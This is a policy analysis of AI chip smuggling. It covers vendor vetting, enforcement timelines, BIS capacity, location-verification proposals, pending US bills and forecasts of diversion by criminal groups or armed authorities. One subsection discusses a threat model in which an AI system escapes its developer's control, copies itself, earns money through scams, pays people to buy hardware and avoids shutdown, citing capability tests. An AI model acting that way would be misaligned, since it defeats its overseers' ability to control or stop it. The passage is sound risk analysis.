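A customer review can stop a whole order before anything ships. In early 2024 a review ended the 750-server purchase in a Thai company's name, and the same group's attempt to buy 500 more also failed. The two orders would have included about 8,800 controlled chips. Other interventions stopped far fewer: about 130 chips in the Janford case, up to 2,000 in Operation Gatekeeper, 448 B300s that never left Taiwan, and about 240 chips at Kuala Lumpur airport if each of the 30 servers there held eight. The Thai orders make up about three-quarters of the chips in these cases. This comparison is rough because the second order may have been meant to replace the first, and the buyers could have gone to another seller.

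Customer vetting has failed when the buyer looked plausible and the paperwork was false. Prosecutors say that happened in the Earthmade case and in Singapore, where Dell, Supermicro and Asus sold about $390 million of servers. Nvidia is usually further from the end user than the server makers are. Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* reports that Jensen Huang told senators in December 2026 that Nvidia requires its direct customers to obey export controls but has very little visibility after that.

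Site visits should be harder for a buyer to pass than paperwork checks. Taiwanese prosecutors in the B300 case describe a review process in which company staff must inspect the customer's premises if an order exceeds eight high-end AI servers, the Associated Press reported. Eight such servers normally hold 64 chips, so the requirement covers any single order of a few hundred chips. Inspections still depend on the company's own staff. Prosecutors allege that an Nvidia manager authorised the release of the B300s, and 74 servers reached China.

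Nvidia suspended shipments to Megaspeed after a visit to a site in Malaysia found unopened boxes, even though it had no proof that anything was missing. But that was in June 2025, and Megaspeed had been in business since 2023.

In the largest inspection in the public record, Supermicro's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that these were dummies. If so, more frequent visits of the same kind might not have helped, because the staff counted the machines but evidently did not establish what they were.

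The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also completed 1,840 end-use checks of its own in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Only 54 took place before shipment, and the other 1,786 were post-shipment verifications, in which an official goes to see whether the goods are where the exporter said they would be. These figures cover all controlled products, including machine tools and aircraft parts.

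Until November 2026, most buyers in Malaysia and Singapore needed no licence for AI chips, so BIS had no application to check before shipment. A visit after delivery can expose a false address, as it did with ALX's declared recipient in Singapore, but by then it is usually too late to recover the chips.

Customs officers are present when the goods ship, but they see thousands of crates and mostly have to rely on the declaration. In *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a CSIS study, Harithas concludes that evasion is probably more common than officials suspect. He proposes that the government certify chip distributors and approve carriers, which would have to tell BIS about any consignment that did not arrive within a set time. That could shorten the wait for a first warning from months to days or weeks, at least for shipments that leave through declared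 channels.

### From first shipment to charges

The table gives the time from the first known shipment or purchase to the first intervention, and then to criminal charges or the nearest equivalent. Intervention means seizing goods, raiding premises or cutting off the buyer. Chip numbers are the estimates from earlier sections.

| Case | Start | First known intervention | Charges or equivalent | Chips moved meanwhile |
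|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shreya, to Russia | April 2024 | None before sanctions | US sanctions, October 2024 (6 months) | About 8,000 |
| Hao Global | October 2024 | Undated seizures; the scheme ended in May 2025 (about 7 months) | Guilty plea, October 2025 (12 months) | 1,776 |
| Janford Realtor | October 2024 | Undated seizures | Arrests, November 2025 (13 months) | 400 |
| Singapore fraud case | November 2023 | Raids, February 2025 (15 months) | The next day (15 months) | Up to about 11,000 |
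| Supermicro | Some time in 2024 | None known before the arrests | March 2026 (15 to 26 months) | At least 8,200 to 14,500 |
| Earthmade | January 2024, the first dated order | None known before the arrest | September 2026 (32 months) | About 8,500 |
| ALX Solutions | October 2022 | Undated search | August 2025 (34 months) | About 600 to 3,600 |
| Megaspeed | Some time in 2023 | Nvidia's no-sell listing, June 2025 (18 to 29 months) | US Entity List, November 2026 (35 to 46 months); no charges | Up to 50,000 unaccounted for; no diversion proved |

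In the six criminal cases, charges or a plea came between one and nearly three years after the diversion began. Press accounts don't give the Taiwanese prosecutors' date for the first B300 shipment, but that chip has been on the market only since about mid-2025, so the 74 servers must have reached China no more than about a year before the charges in August 2026.

These gaps overstate how long diversion went unnoticed. Investigators often know about a scheme well before they charge anyone, and may keep quiet while they look for the people behind it. In the Earthmade case, a Malaysian official allegedly had a written admission two and a half years before the arrest. In the Thai case, about two years passed between the chipmaker's check and the complaints.

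The gaps in the table, though, probably understate how long diversion goes unnoticed across the trade as a whole. The table contains only detected schemes, and a scheme that began in 2024 and is still running has no end date. Schemes that take investigators longer to find are also more likely to be missing so far.

The delays matter because the chips move much faster than enforcement. Earthmade took in enough money for roughly 500 H100s a month, so it could have bought 3,000 in the six months that the United States took to sanction Shreya, the shortest delay in the table. At that rate, a buyer who wanted 1,000 chips could have had them in two months. The Supermicro servers allegedly moved much faster still. Arrests may end a trader's business and deter others, but in most of these cases they came after the customers had their machines.

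Luck and informants seem to have exposed more diversion than routine inspection has. An anonymous tip started the Singapore case, journalists found the Russian shipments in trade data, and Supermicro says its cooperation led to the arrests of its former employees in Taiwan. The search for ALX's missing recipient may be an exception, but it is unclear from public accounts whether the search started the investigation or resulted from it.

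### Who does the checking

BIS enforces American export controls on all goods with fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them overseas, according to a report in The Atlantic summarised in RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, an account of the bureau's budget request, gives 25 export control officers abroad. The larger number may include unfilled posts, or the two sources may count different jobs.

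Officers at embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the end-use checks in fiscal 2025, or roughly 1,620. That is about 65 checks per officer if there were 25 officers, or 135 if there were only 12. Either workload leaves little time to trace a batch of servers when the declared address turns out to be empty.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. The administration has asked Congress to raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million in fiscal 2027, which began in October, and to add 370 enforcement positions (Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*). The current budget of $122 million is less than a quarter of the value of the Supermicro servers that allegedly went to China in three weeks of 2025.

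The request for the whole bureau is $450 million and 1,077 positions. It would fund 290 new special agents, more than doubling the current number, and increase the number of officers stationed abroad from 25 to over 65. A Senate bill would provide $414.2 million, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Congress had not approved the extra agents by late November.

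BIS has also lost staff. Former officials estimate that up to 50 skilled employees left the Commerce Department over 18 months, including specialists in semiconductors and export enforcement. The Atlantic reported that Commerce also moved BIS agents to the security detail of the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, typically three or four at a time. The department acknowledged the temporary assignments, citing threats against him, and said it had increased the number of agents, without giving figures. Three or four agents are about 2% of the force, so the departures probably matter more. On 20 November, the department's inspector general opened an evaluation of how BIS oversees advanced chips.

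BIS reports that civil and criminal penalties grew from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but the increase is a poor measure of this work because some of the largest penalties did not concern smuggled AI servers. A case against the software company Cadence accounts for $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties for 2025. The largest settlement in 2026 was $252 million from Applied Materials, over chipmaking equipment.

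### Proving where a chip is

Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) point out in *5G CATS* that, in the smuggling cases so far, investigators have worked out the route from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards. Location verification would provide evidence while the chip is in use. In the usual design, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with an internal secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange.

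The signature identifies the chip, and the time limits how far away it can be, since no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so the greatest possible distance is

distance = (200 km per millisecond × round-trip time) ÷ 2.

A chip that answers in 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of the server. A slow answer is much weaker evidence of location, because computers and networks also add delays. The verifier has to allow for the slowest legitimate reply, and each extra millisecond allowed adds 100 kilometres of uncertainty.

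Nvidia's version is Fleet Intelligence, a software service it introduced in 2025 and made generally available in May 2026. The customer installs a small program on each server, and the program sends readings such as temperature, power use and errors to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia describes the program as read-only, meaning it cannot change how the machine works. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the service infers location from these readings and communication delays.

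Fleet Intelligence can also check that a chip is genuine. The chip signs a report on its own configuration, and Nvidia compares the report with the expected values, daily or on request. This works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the Hopper generation, so H100s and H200s, the chips in most of the American court cases, can appear in the inventory without that proof.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence at every neocloud (a company whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It said the requirement was for BIS audits. At the time, the service covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, while Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000. Even if every chip covered were a B300, the total would be about 350,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), less than 2% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia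 Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not published a start date or its exact method for establishing location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company has disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply.

A November 2026 proposal by Rajaraman and colleagues would build the check into the hardware by putting a 5G radio, a cryptographic unit and a lock in the same package as the processor. A licensed carrier, not the chip's owner, would run a separate 5G cell at each approved site. After each successful check, the chip would be allowed to compute for a short period. If a check failed, work would stop when that period ended and resume after the next successful check. An earlier design that the team builds on erases the chip's key after a failure, which would eventually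 disable compliant chips too, because about one in a thousand of their replies arrives too late.

In simulation, honest replies over ordinary 5G varied by about 39 milliseconds, which leaves roughly 3,900 kilometres of uncertainty. With a 5G service designed for fast, reliable messages, the variation fell to 2.6 milliseconds, or about 260 kilometres. That would be easily precise enough to distinguish a data centre in Kuala Lumpur from one in Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres away, but ordinary 5G would not.

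These results come from a simulated cell with one device and no other traffic. Nobody has built the hardware, and the simulations leave out the check against the carrier's own records. The method would also need new chip packages, so it would not work on accelerators already sold.

### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make some form of verification compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The Commerce Secretary would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips exported to, re-exported to or transferred within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether a chip had gone to a prohibited destination.

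*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes bill text that would accept timed location signals, other software, firmware or hardware methods, or periodic audits at the user's site. The Commerce Department would choose among them. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced and that a year is too long to wait. The Supermicro count lends some support to her complaint about audits, because an inspection could satisfy the bill's wording and be no more thorough than that count.

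The AI Overwatch Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42–2 in January 2026, deals with lawful sales. As introduced in the House, it required Commerce to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip licences for China, so that Congress could try to block them by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The version now before Congress would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also has provisions against Chinese companies using chips in overseas data centres.

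Neither bill was law in early December 2026, but both were close. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill, along with the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed on 3 December (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Both chambers still had to pass the final package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but in November the administration had not endorsed the three measures (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). If the Chip Security Act becomes law in December 2026, its tracking requirement could take effect as late as December 2027.

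### The argument over compulsory tracking

Supporters of location verification point to weak enforcement of existing rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that export controls assume somebody can confirm who is using a chip after its sale and detect its diversion through a third country, but do not provide the means to do so. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, says in *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* that location verification would let BIS concentrate its few investigators on suspicious chips. It also argues that Washington could then permit more exports, because it would have less reason to restrict whole countries out of fear of diversion.

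The Supermicro case best illustrates this argument. If the warehouse had been meant to hold Blackwell servers, and Supermicro had asked for a signed reply from each chip, the dummy servers could not have supplied one. But many of the real servers held H100s and H200s, so Nvidia's current authentication would have covered only part of the order.

Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which it is a member, have raised several objections to the tracking mandates, which the association called "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill who has worked with Nvidia's representatives on the technical questions, says they told him privately that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology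 Review interview, reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. Foster is not neutral, since he wants the bill to pass. Fleet Intelligence is stronger evidence that tracking is feasible, because Nvidia now promotes it to Congress as a remedy for smuggling. It has not been tested on owners who have something to hide.

Another objection is that customers may fear that a manufacturer or government with access to a chip could one day shut it down. Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features for similar reasons, according to Vietnam Star. Nvidia has said, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products," according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*, and the company stresses that Fleet Intelligence contains no kill switch or backdoor.

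The usual reply is that the bill prescribes no particular technology, and that software can report a chip's location without being able to disable the chip. TechSpot describes Nvidia's program this way. That reply works for Fleet Intelligence but not for the 5G proposal, which is meant to stop a chip that fails its check.

Honest customers would also bear some of the burden. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server supplier with a hub in Malaysia, said that properly vetted customers there already faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the November licence rule. Yet he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval. This is one supplier's view, but it suggests that buyers in countries that now need licences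 may accept tracking to get them.

A mandate can be useful even if chips can still be tampered with. Ansari argues that the standard should be whether tampering can be detected, as in nuclear inspections. If a registered chip in Johor stopped reporting, investigators would have a serial number, a last known location and an owner to question within days. In the cases so far, they have often had to start with a shipping document that was already a year old.

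Tracked chips would still need inspection. A server in its packaging cannot respond to a signal, so somebody would have to open boxes like those Nvidia's staff could not open at Megaspeed. A chip's location also does not show who is renting it, so investigators would still need the data centre's customer records.

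## Could an operator in a weakly governed territory gather thousands?

Buyers in China have obtained chips by the thousand, usually before investigators caught up with their suppliers. An operator in a collapsing state or a breakaway region would have to do the same with different funding, sellers and destination, and there seems to be no published forecast for that case. The closest are two forecasts from October 2023 about China. They described how large-scale smuggling might work before much of it had come to light, so later cases can show which of their assumptions held up.

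### Two routes, as forecasters saw them in 2023

Grunewald and Aird (2023) asked how many advanced chips people linked to the Chinese state could smuggle in 2025 if they seriously tried and the United States added no new countermeasures. Their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is titled *AI chip smuggling into China* and analyzes two routes.

On the first route, many shell companies in several Asian countries each buy a few chips from a local distributor. Grunewald and Aird counted 21 Nvidia distributors in ten likely transit countries. They assumed that 60% of the distributors would sell to a shell company at any given time, that there would be 1.7 times as many distributors by 2025, that each would supply three such companies, and that each company would buy 100 chips a year. They also assumed that 2% of the chips would get lost on the way. Multiplied together,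 these assumptions give

21 × 0.6 × 1.7 × 3 × 100 × 0.98 ≈ 6,300 chips a year.

The published estimate for this route is only 1,500, with a 95% interval from 10 to 190,000. It comes from a simulation that draws the inputs at random. Random draws would not normally lower the middle result to a quarter of the product of the inputs, and the listed assumptions do not explain the difference.

The second route needs only a few companies. Smugglers set up real cloud businesses as fronts, buy in bulk from Nvidia or a server maker, rent out some of the chips and send the rest to China. Grunewald and Aird assumed two fronts at a time, each buying 8,000 chips a year and diverting 80% of them:

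2 × 8,000 × 0.8 × 0.98 ≈ 12,500 chips a year.

The simulation gives an estimate of 14,000 chips, with an interval from 900 to 210,000. An export-enforcement expert said such a scheme sounded feasible and could go unnoticed for years.

Their overall estimate was 5,500 chips in 2025, with an interval from 150 to 200,000 and about a 20% chance of more than 25,000. They placed it between the figures for the two routes, partly from a general sense that smuggling on this scale is harder than it looks. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) came out later that month and builds on the same research, so it is hardly an independent estimate. It estimates that hundreds of chips, or possibly the low thousands, were smuggled in 2023, and that the number would be thousands to tens of thousands a year if people linked to the Chinese state made a real effort.

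### What happened instead

| Year | Forecast made in October 2023 (chips) | Later median estimates (chips) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Hundreds, with an interval of 25 to 5,000 (Grunewald and Aird); hundreds, possibly low thousands (CNAS) | None |
| 2024 | None | 136,000 (Grunewald and Fist) to 169,000 (Epoch AI) |
| 2025 | 5,500, with an interval of 150 to 200,000 (Grunewald and Aird) | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) to 280,000 (Epoch AI) |

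The forecast for 2025 was too low by a factor of about 40 to 50, if the later estimates are right. Both later medians are above the top of the forecast's interval, even though its upper bound was more than a thousand times its lower bound. In the Supermicro case alone, prosecutors allege that servers holding perhaps 8,200 to 14,500 chips reached China in three weeks, more than the forecast total for the whole year. Grunewald and Aird were also estimating what a state-backed effort could achieve, whereas most of the traders in the court cases look like private dealers after a profit.

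The guess for 2023 is harder to check, because the later estimates begin in 2024. It may have been low too. Li Ming, a defendant in the Singapore fraud case, allegedly made his false statements to Supermicro in late 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that he bought about 5,600 H100s. If those chips reached China before the end of 2023, they alone would exceed the top of Grunewald and Aird's interval. But officials have traced the Singapore servers only as far as Malaysia, and some of the deliveries may have come in 2024.

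Smuggling probably jumped in 2024, whatever its earlier level. Grunewald and Aird published while Chinese companies could still lawfully buy the H800, and did not expect large-scale smuggling until the gap between lawful and restricted chips widened. Less than two weeks after they published, the US government announced the end of H800 sales.

The forecasts were much better on methods than on quantities. They had cloud fronts carrying about nine times as many chips as shell companies, and two large intermediaries now account for 89% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. They included the possibility of an insider approving a sale despite warning signs, and Taiwanese prosecutors now allege that an Nvidia manager did this. They listed Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand, Indonesia, India and Vietnam among the likely transit countries, and each has since appeared in a criminal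 case or a trade study.

Their main mistake seems to have been underestimating how many chips each buyer would purchase. They assumed 100 chips a year for a shell company, but Epoch AI attributes 5,600 to Li. They assumed 8,000 a year for a front, but the pass-through company in the Supermicro case bought perhaps 20,000 to 35,000. They also assumed that smugglers would charge only enough to cover their costs. A dealer who can resell chips at one and a half times the purchase price has good reason to buy as many as customers will pay for.

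### What the largest lots had in common

In nearly all the large cases, the buyer looked genuine. Aperia and Megaspeed had cloud businesses, and insiders allegedly helped the pass-through company in the Supermicro case present itself as the real user. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war*, an opinion article, mentions a Bangkok firm tied to Thailand's national AI programme. That tie would make it a very convincing customer to a server maker. US authorities publicly accused the firm in May 2026 of helping to divert billions of dollars' worth of servers.

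The seller was either willing or deceived, and sometimes some of its staff were willing while others were deceived. Checks did not always prevent diversion. Epoch AI notes that a broker arranged a $120 million order of about 2,400 H100s for a company in eastern China. The order was large enough that it triggered a compulsory visit by Nvidia staff to make sure the equipment was properly installed, but the chips still went to China.

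The lots of several thousand chips also required $120 million to $510 million, which came from customers in China or Russia who had banks willing to transfer it.

Finally, the goods passed through working ports and ended up somewhere with power and cooling. The intermediary did not need much of either, because only the final destination, China, had to have data centres. According to the indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, the Supermicro pass-through company had no capacity to store or use most of what it bought.

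Grunewald and Aird ranked local demand for AI chips first and weak rule of law second among the features that make a country a good place to obtain chips for smuggling. A weakly governed territory has weak rule of law but little local demand. They gave tiny companies in Laos suddenly wanting large numbers of H100s as an example of a suspicious order. The same order from Benghazi would look even stranger, and the seller would need an export licence, which officials would refuse by default. An operator there would almost certainly depend on a buyer in another country, which adds a border crossing and several people who could reveal the scheme or steal the chips.

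### A criminal group

Criminal groups that run online fraud from compounds in Myanmar and neighbouring countries take in billions of dollars a year by most estimates. The richest could afford 1,000 B300s, which would cost $63 million to $75 million in total. Paying an authorised seller would be harder, because the server maker and its bank will both want to know where the money came from. A grey-market dealer may ask fewer questions, but charges more and can usually supply only chips that other smugglers have already brought in.

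These groups have some of the other things they need. They already use shell companies to launder money, and their compounds bring in computers, generators and satellite internet terminals. But a shell company alone is a poor disguise for a large order, as the failed attempt to buy 750 servers in a Thai company's name suggests. A criminal group would need a business more like Megaspeed, with a real data centre and real customers, and a group that owned one might well earn more by running it.

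The bigger doubt is whether a criminal group would want thousands of chips. Fraud does not require training a large model. A group could use online AI services or run a freely available model on its own hardware. One eight-chip server can handle hundreds of written conversations at once, so a few dozen chips would be enough for a large operation. A group might still buy more for resale, but the best customers are in China, and it would have no reason to send the chips through Myanmar.

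### An armed authority with a foreign backer

An armed movement or a breakaway government could gather chips more easily with a foreign backer to buy them. Shreya's sales to Russia are the closest precedent, since the drug maker's debts to a Moscow bank may have made the trade easier to settle. Some armed authorities also control a port or an airport. The mining hall in Benghazi shows that someone in eastern Libya could find enough power for at least 1,000 current accelerators.

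It is less clear that a backer would want to send the chips. Governments that can buy American chips freely would risk their own supply. The November rule lets Washington extend its licence requirement to more countries, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A government caught passing on chips would be an obvious candidate. Russia and Iran have less to lose, but they are short of accelerators. China has more than either and could send Chinese-made accelerators that do not depend on an American licence, but those are also in demand at home.

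Any of these backers could also keep the machines in its own data centre and give a local ally access over the internet. That would be cheaper and safer than sending $70 million of servers to a place where a rival militia might seize them. A backer would probably send hardware only if the ally had to work without a reliable connection, for example to process drone video or intercepted messages close to the fighting. Such work might use tens of chips, perhaps a few hundred.

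An armed authority is closer than a criminal group to having the means to gather 1,000 chips, but its motive is almost as weak. The argument would change if a backer wanted to hide its own computing. A large cluster would be harder to find in a country where officials do not publish trade data than in Moscow or Abu Dhabi, though its heat and electricity use would still be visible from above.

### An AI system working through people

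The least familiar operator is an AI system that runs outside its developer's control and pays people to act for it. Safety researchers call the broader danger *autonomous replication*, in which an AI system copies itself to new computers and supports itself there. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) divides this into four capabilities, including extracting the model's own files, deploying a copy on new machines, and obtaining money or computing power. In the institute's 2025 tests, models could rent cloud servers but struggled with the identity checks that some providers require. Models have improved a great deal since, so that result is a poor guide to what current ones can do.

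*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) describes a scenario in which AI agents escape control or are stolen, earn money, for instance through online scams, and spend it on more computing power while avoiding being shut down. METR, the American organisation that published it, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and found no decisive barrier to the agents reaching a large scale. However, the scenario covers computing power of any kind, and the agents would rent much of it. Agents renting a few servers in each of several countries would not need a warehouse of chips in a weakly governed territory such as Somalia.

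Sceptics' objections to the scenario apply more strongly to buying hardware. Each person the system hires is one more who might notice something odd or report it. Crime may be hard to stop, but buying computing power involves contracts, deliveries and payments that companies and governments can police. Legitimate developers also own so many more chips that escaped agents would struggle to compete with them.

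People who take the scenario seriously have answers to some of these objections. Running copies of a model may need only a competent software engineer, and shutting down every such operation could be very difficult even if limiting their size is not. Some of them concede that the world could keep escaped agents out of most of the chip supply, and that this would get easier as manufacturers handled new chips more carefully. They claim that a small population of agents could persist, which requires tens or hundreds of chips rather than thousands.

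Police in a weakly governed territory would be unlikely to raid a building that housed an AI system's chips, but the system would depend entirely on the people who controlled the building. Unlike a company in Singapore that loses its servers to a dishonest contractor, an AI system could not sue anywhere, and in a place without working courts its human agents could simply keep the machines. Paying them in stages or threatening to expose them would be weak protection for $70 million of hardware. None of the cases described so far involves an AI system buying accelerators.

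### Checking three sizes

The table shows what 100, 1,000 and 10,000 current accelerators would involve, using B300s in eight-chip servers as the example. The power figures assume about 14 kilowatts per server and exclude cooling. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025, about 480,000 H100e, serves as a proxy for the size of the grey market.

| | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
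| Servers | 13 | 125 | 1,250 |
| Weight | About 2 tonnes | 16 to 19 tonnes | 160 to 190 tonnes |
| Power | 0.2 megawatts | 1.8 megawatts | 18 megawatts |
| Computing power | 350 H100e | 3,500 H100e | 35,000 H100e |
| Share of the 2025 grey market in China | 0.07% | 0.7% | 7% |
| Compared with Russia's 8,000 H100s | 4% | 44% | More than four times as much |
| Closest precedent | 128 B300s sent directly from Taiwan to China | 592 B300s that reached China, out of 1,040 sought | Supermicro's alleged 8,200 to 14,500 chips, mostly older |
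| Chance that 5,000 random inspections a year would pick at least one | 5% | 39% | 99% |

Comparing an order with the Chinese market makes it look easier to fill than it would be for an operator elsewhere. A thousand B300s would add little to what smugglers brought into China in 2025, but they would have nearly half the computing power of the largest known delivery to any other restricted country. All the precedents for current chips also involve China.

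The last row comes from a proposal by CNAS that the United States has not adopted. Officials would keep a registry of exported chips, choose some at random and require each owner to produce the chip at short notice. If *N* chips out of a registry of *S* are missing, the chance that *n* inspections pick at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *N*/*S*)ⁿ.

CNAS expected about 5,000 inspections a year once 10 million controlled chips had been exported, and the table uses those numbers. It designed the scheme to detect 10,000 missing chips, and smaller numbers are much harder to detect this way. To be 90% sure of selecting at least one missing chip, officials would need about 2,300 inspections if 10,000 chips were missing, 23,000 if 1,000 were missing and 230,000 if 100 were missing. Even 2,300 is more than the total number of end-use checks that BIS made in fiscal 2025.

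### A hundred chips

A lot of 100 chips is within the range that small traders have repeatedly shipped. The thirteen servers needed to hold them fit on one truck and run on a modest factory's power supply. At ordinary prices, they cost $6 million to $8 million, less than the mining company Goweb spent on equipment for Transnistria in 2018.

The operation would most likely be discovered through an alert salesperson or an informant. Thirteen servers would be enough to require the site visit that Taiwanese prosecutors describe, but a visit to a plausible office elsewhere would show little about where the servers went next. Once they were running in a territory without inspectors, probably nobody outside would know unless someone told them.

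Rack-scale machines make little difference at this size. Two racks would hold 144 chips, but they would need liquid cooling, and a fault in one could idle half the chips. The operator would do better with ordinary servers, which Nvidia's partners still sell.

The November rule matters more to someone who rents chips. It limits computing power for companies from D:5 countries to the equivalent of about 214 B300s. The limit covers a company in Tripoli as well as one in Shanghai, but 100 B300s rented abroad would be well under it.

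### A thousand chips

The Taiwanese case is a close comparison for an operator seeking 1,000 chips. The nine defendants allegedly had help from inside Nvidia, and 57% of the servers they sought reached China. An operator with a similar network might do as well, but the last part of the journey would be harder in a territory without the dealers, data centres and experienced engineers found in Shenzhen. The operator would have to bring in networking equipment, spare parts and technicians, all of which would leave traces.

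An operator could get enough electricity, since 1,000 B300s with cooling would draw perhaps 2.5 megawatts, somewhat less than the Benghazi mine. The same number of chips in 72-chip racks would take 14 racks and a building with a liquid-cooling plant. Racks also carry their own risk of exposure. In the loan documents that led reporters to the Blackwell rack in Shanghai, one serial number identified 72 chips.

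Sellers would be much more likely to notice an order for thousands of chips. Nvidia inspected the site for an order of about 2,400 H100s, and it now intends to track the chips of the foreign cloud companies most likely to place such orders. But inspections and tracking help only while the chips are still at the declared site.

The November 2026 rule ends licence-free delivery in several places, including Malaysia and Singapore. A thousand B300s, at 56 million TPP, would also be nearly five times the limit on computing power rented to D:5 companies.

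According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the data-centre control also covers later transfers and changes of use, even if whoever holds the chips took no part in the original deal. An exporter that sells without a licence must warn the recipient of this. In theory, this makes it harder for a data centre to buy chips lawfully for one purpose and then use them for another, but it depends on the holder asking for permission, which a holder who means to smuggle will not do.

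The rule may also increase supply in the short term, since it has already brought surplus B300s onto the resale market. This gives buyers with cash a better opportunity than usual, even if most owners will find American customers instead.

### Ten thousand chips

Nobody outside China is known to have obtained 10,000 current accelerators illegally. The closest alleged cases involve either a server maker's co-founder and $2.5 billion of purchases or a data-centre company backed by a large Chinese technology group. Epoch AI notes that BIS had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the pass-through company long before the indictment. By then, prosecutors say, most of the servers that the company had ordered for the defendants were on their way to China or already there.

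The servers alone would cost a buyer $630 million to $750 million. The site would need about 18 megawatts for the machines and perhaps 23 with cooling, about seven times as much as the Benghazi mine. Few weakly governed places have that much spare power now that Transnistria has lost its free Russian gas, and a power plant built for the site would be hard to hide from satellites.

Rack-scale products make thousands of chips easier to buy but harder to run at the destination. An order of 10,000 chips is only 139 racks, which a large cloud company can buy without attracting much attention, so a front data centre would find the purchase easier than a small trader would. But the liquid cooling for all 139 racks has to run continuously. Grunewald and Aird's 2023 model did not include this obstacle because it assumed ordinary servers and a destination in China.

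The rule affects operations of this size most. A front company in Malaysia or Singapore would now usually need a licence for every shipment. Fronts could move to countries that need no licence, but an order for 10,000 chips from a country with little AI industry is the kind of anomaly that Grunewald and Aird expected sellers to question. Outsiders could also notice the order in customs data. Reporters found Russia's 8,000 H100s in trade records within about two months of the last shipment, and an order of 10,000 B300s would be worth more than twice as much.
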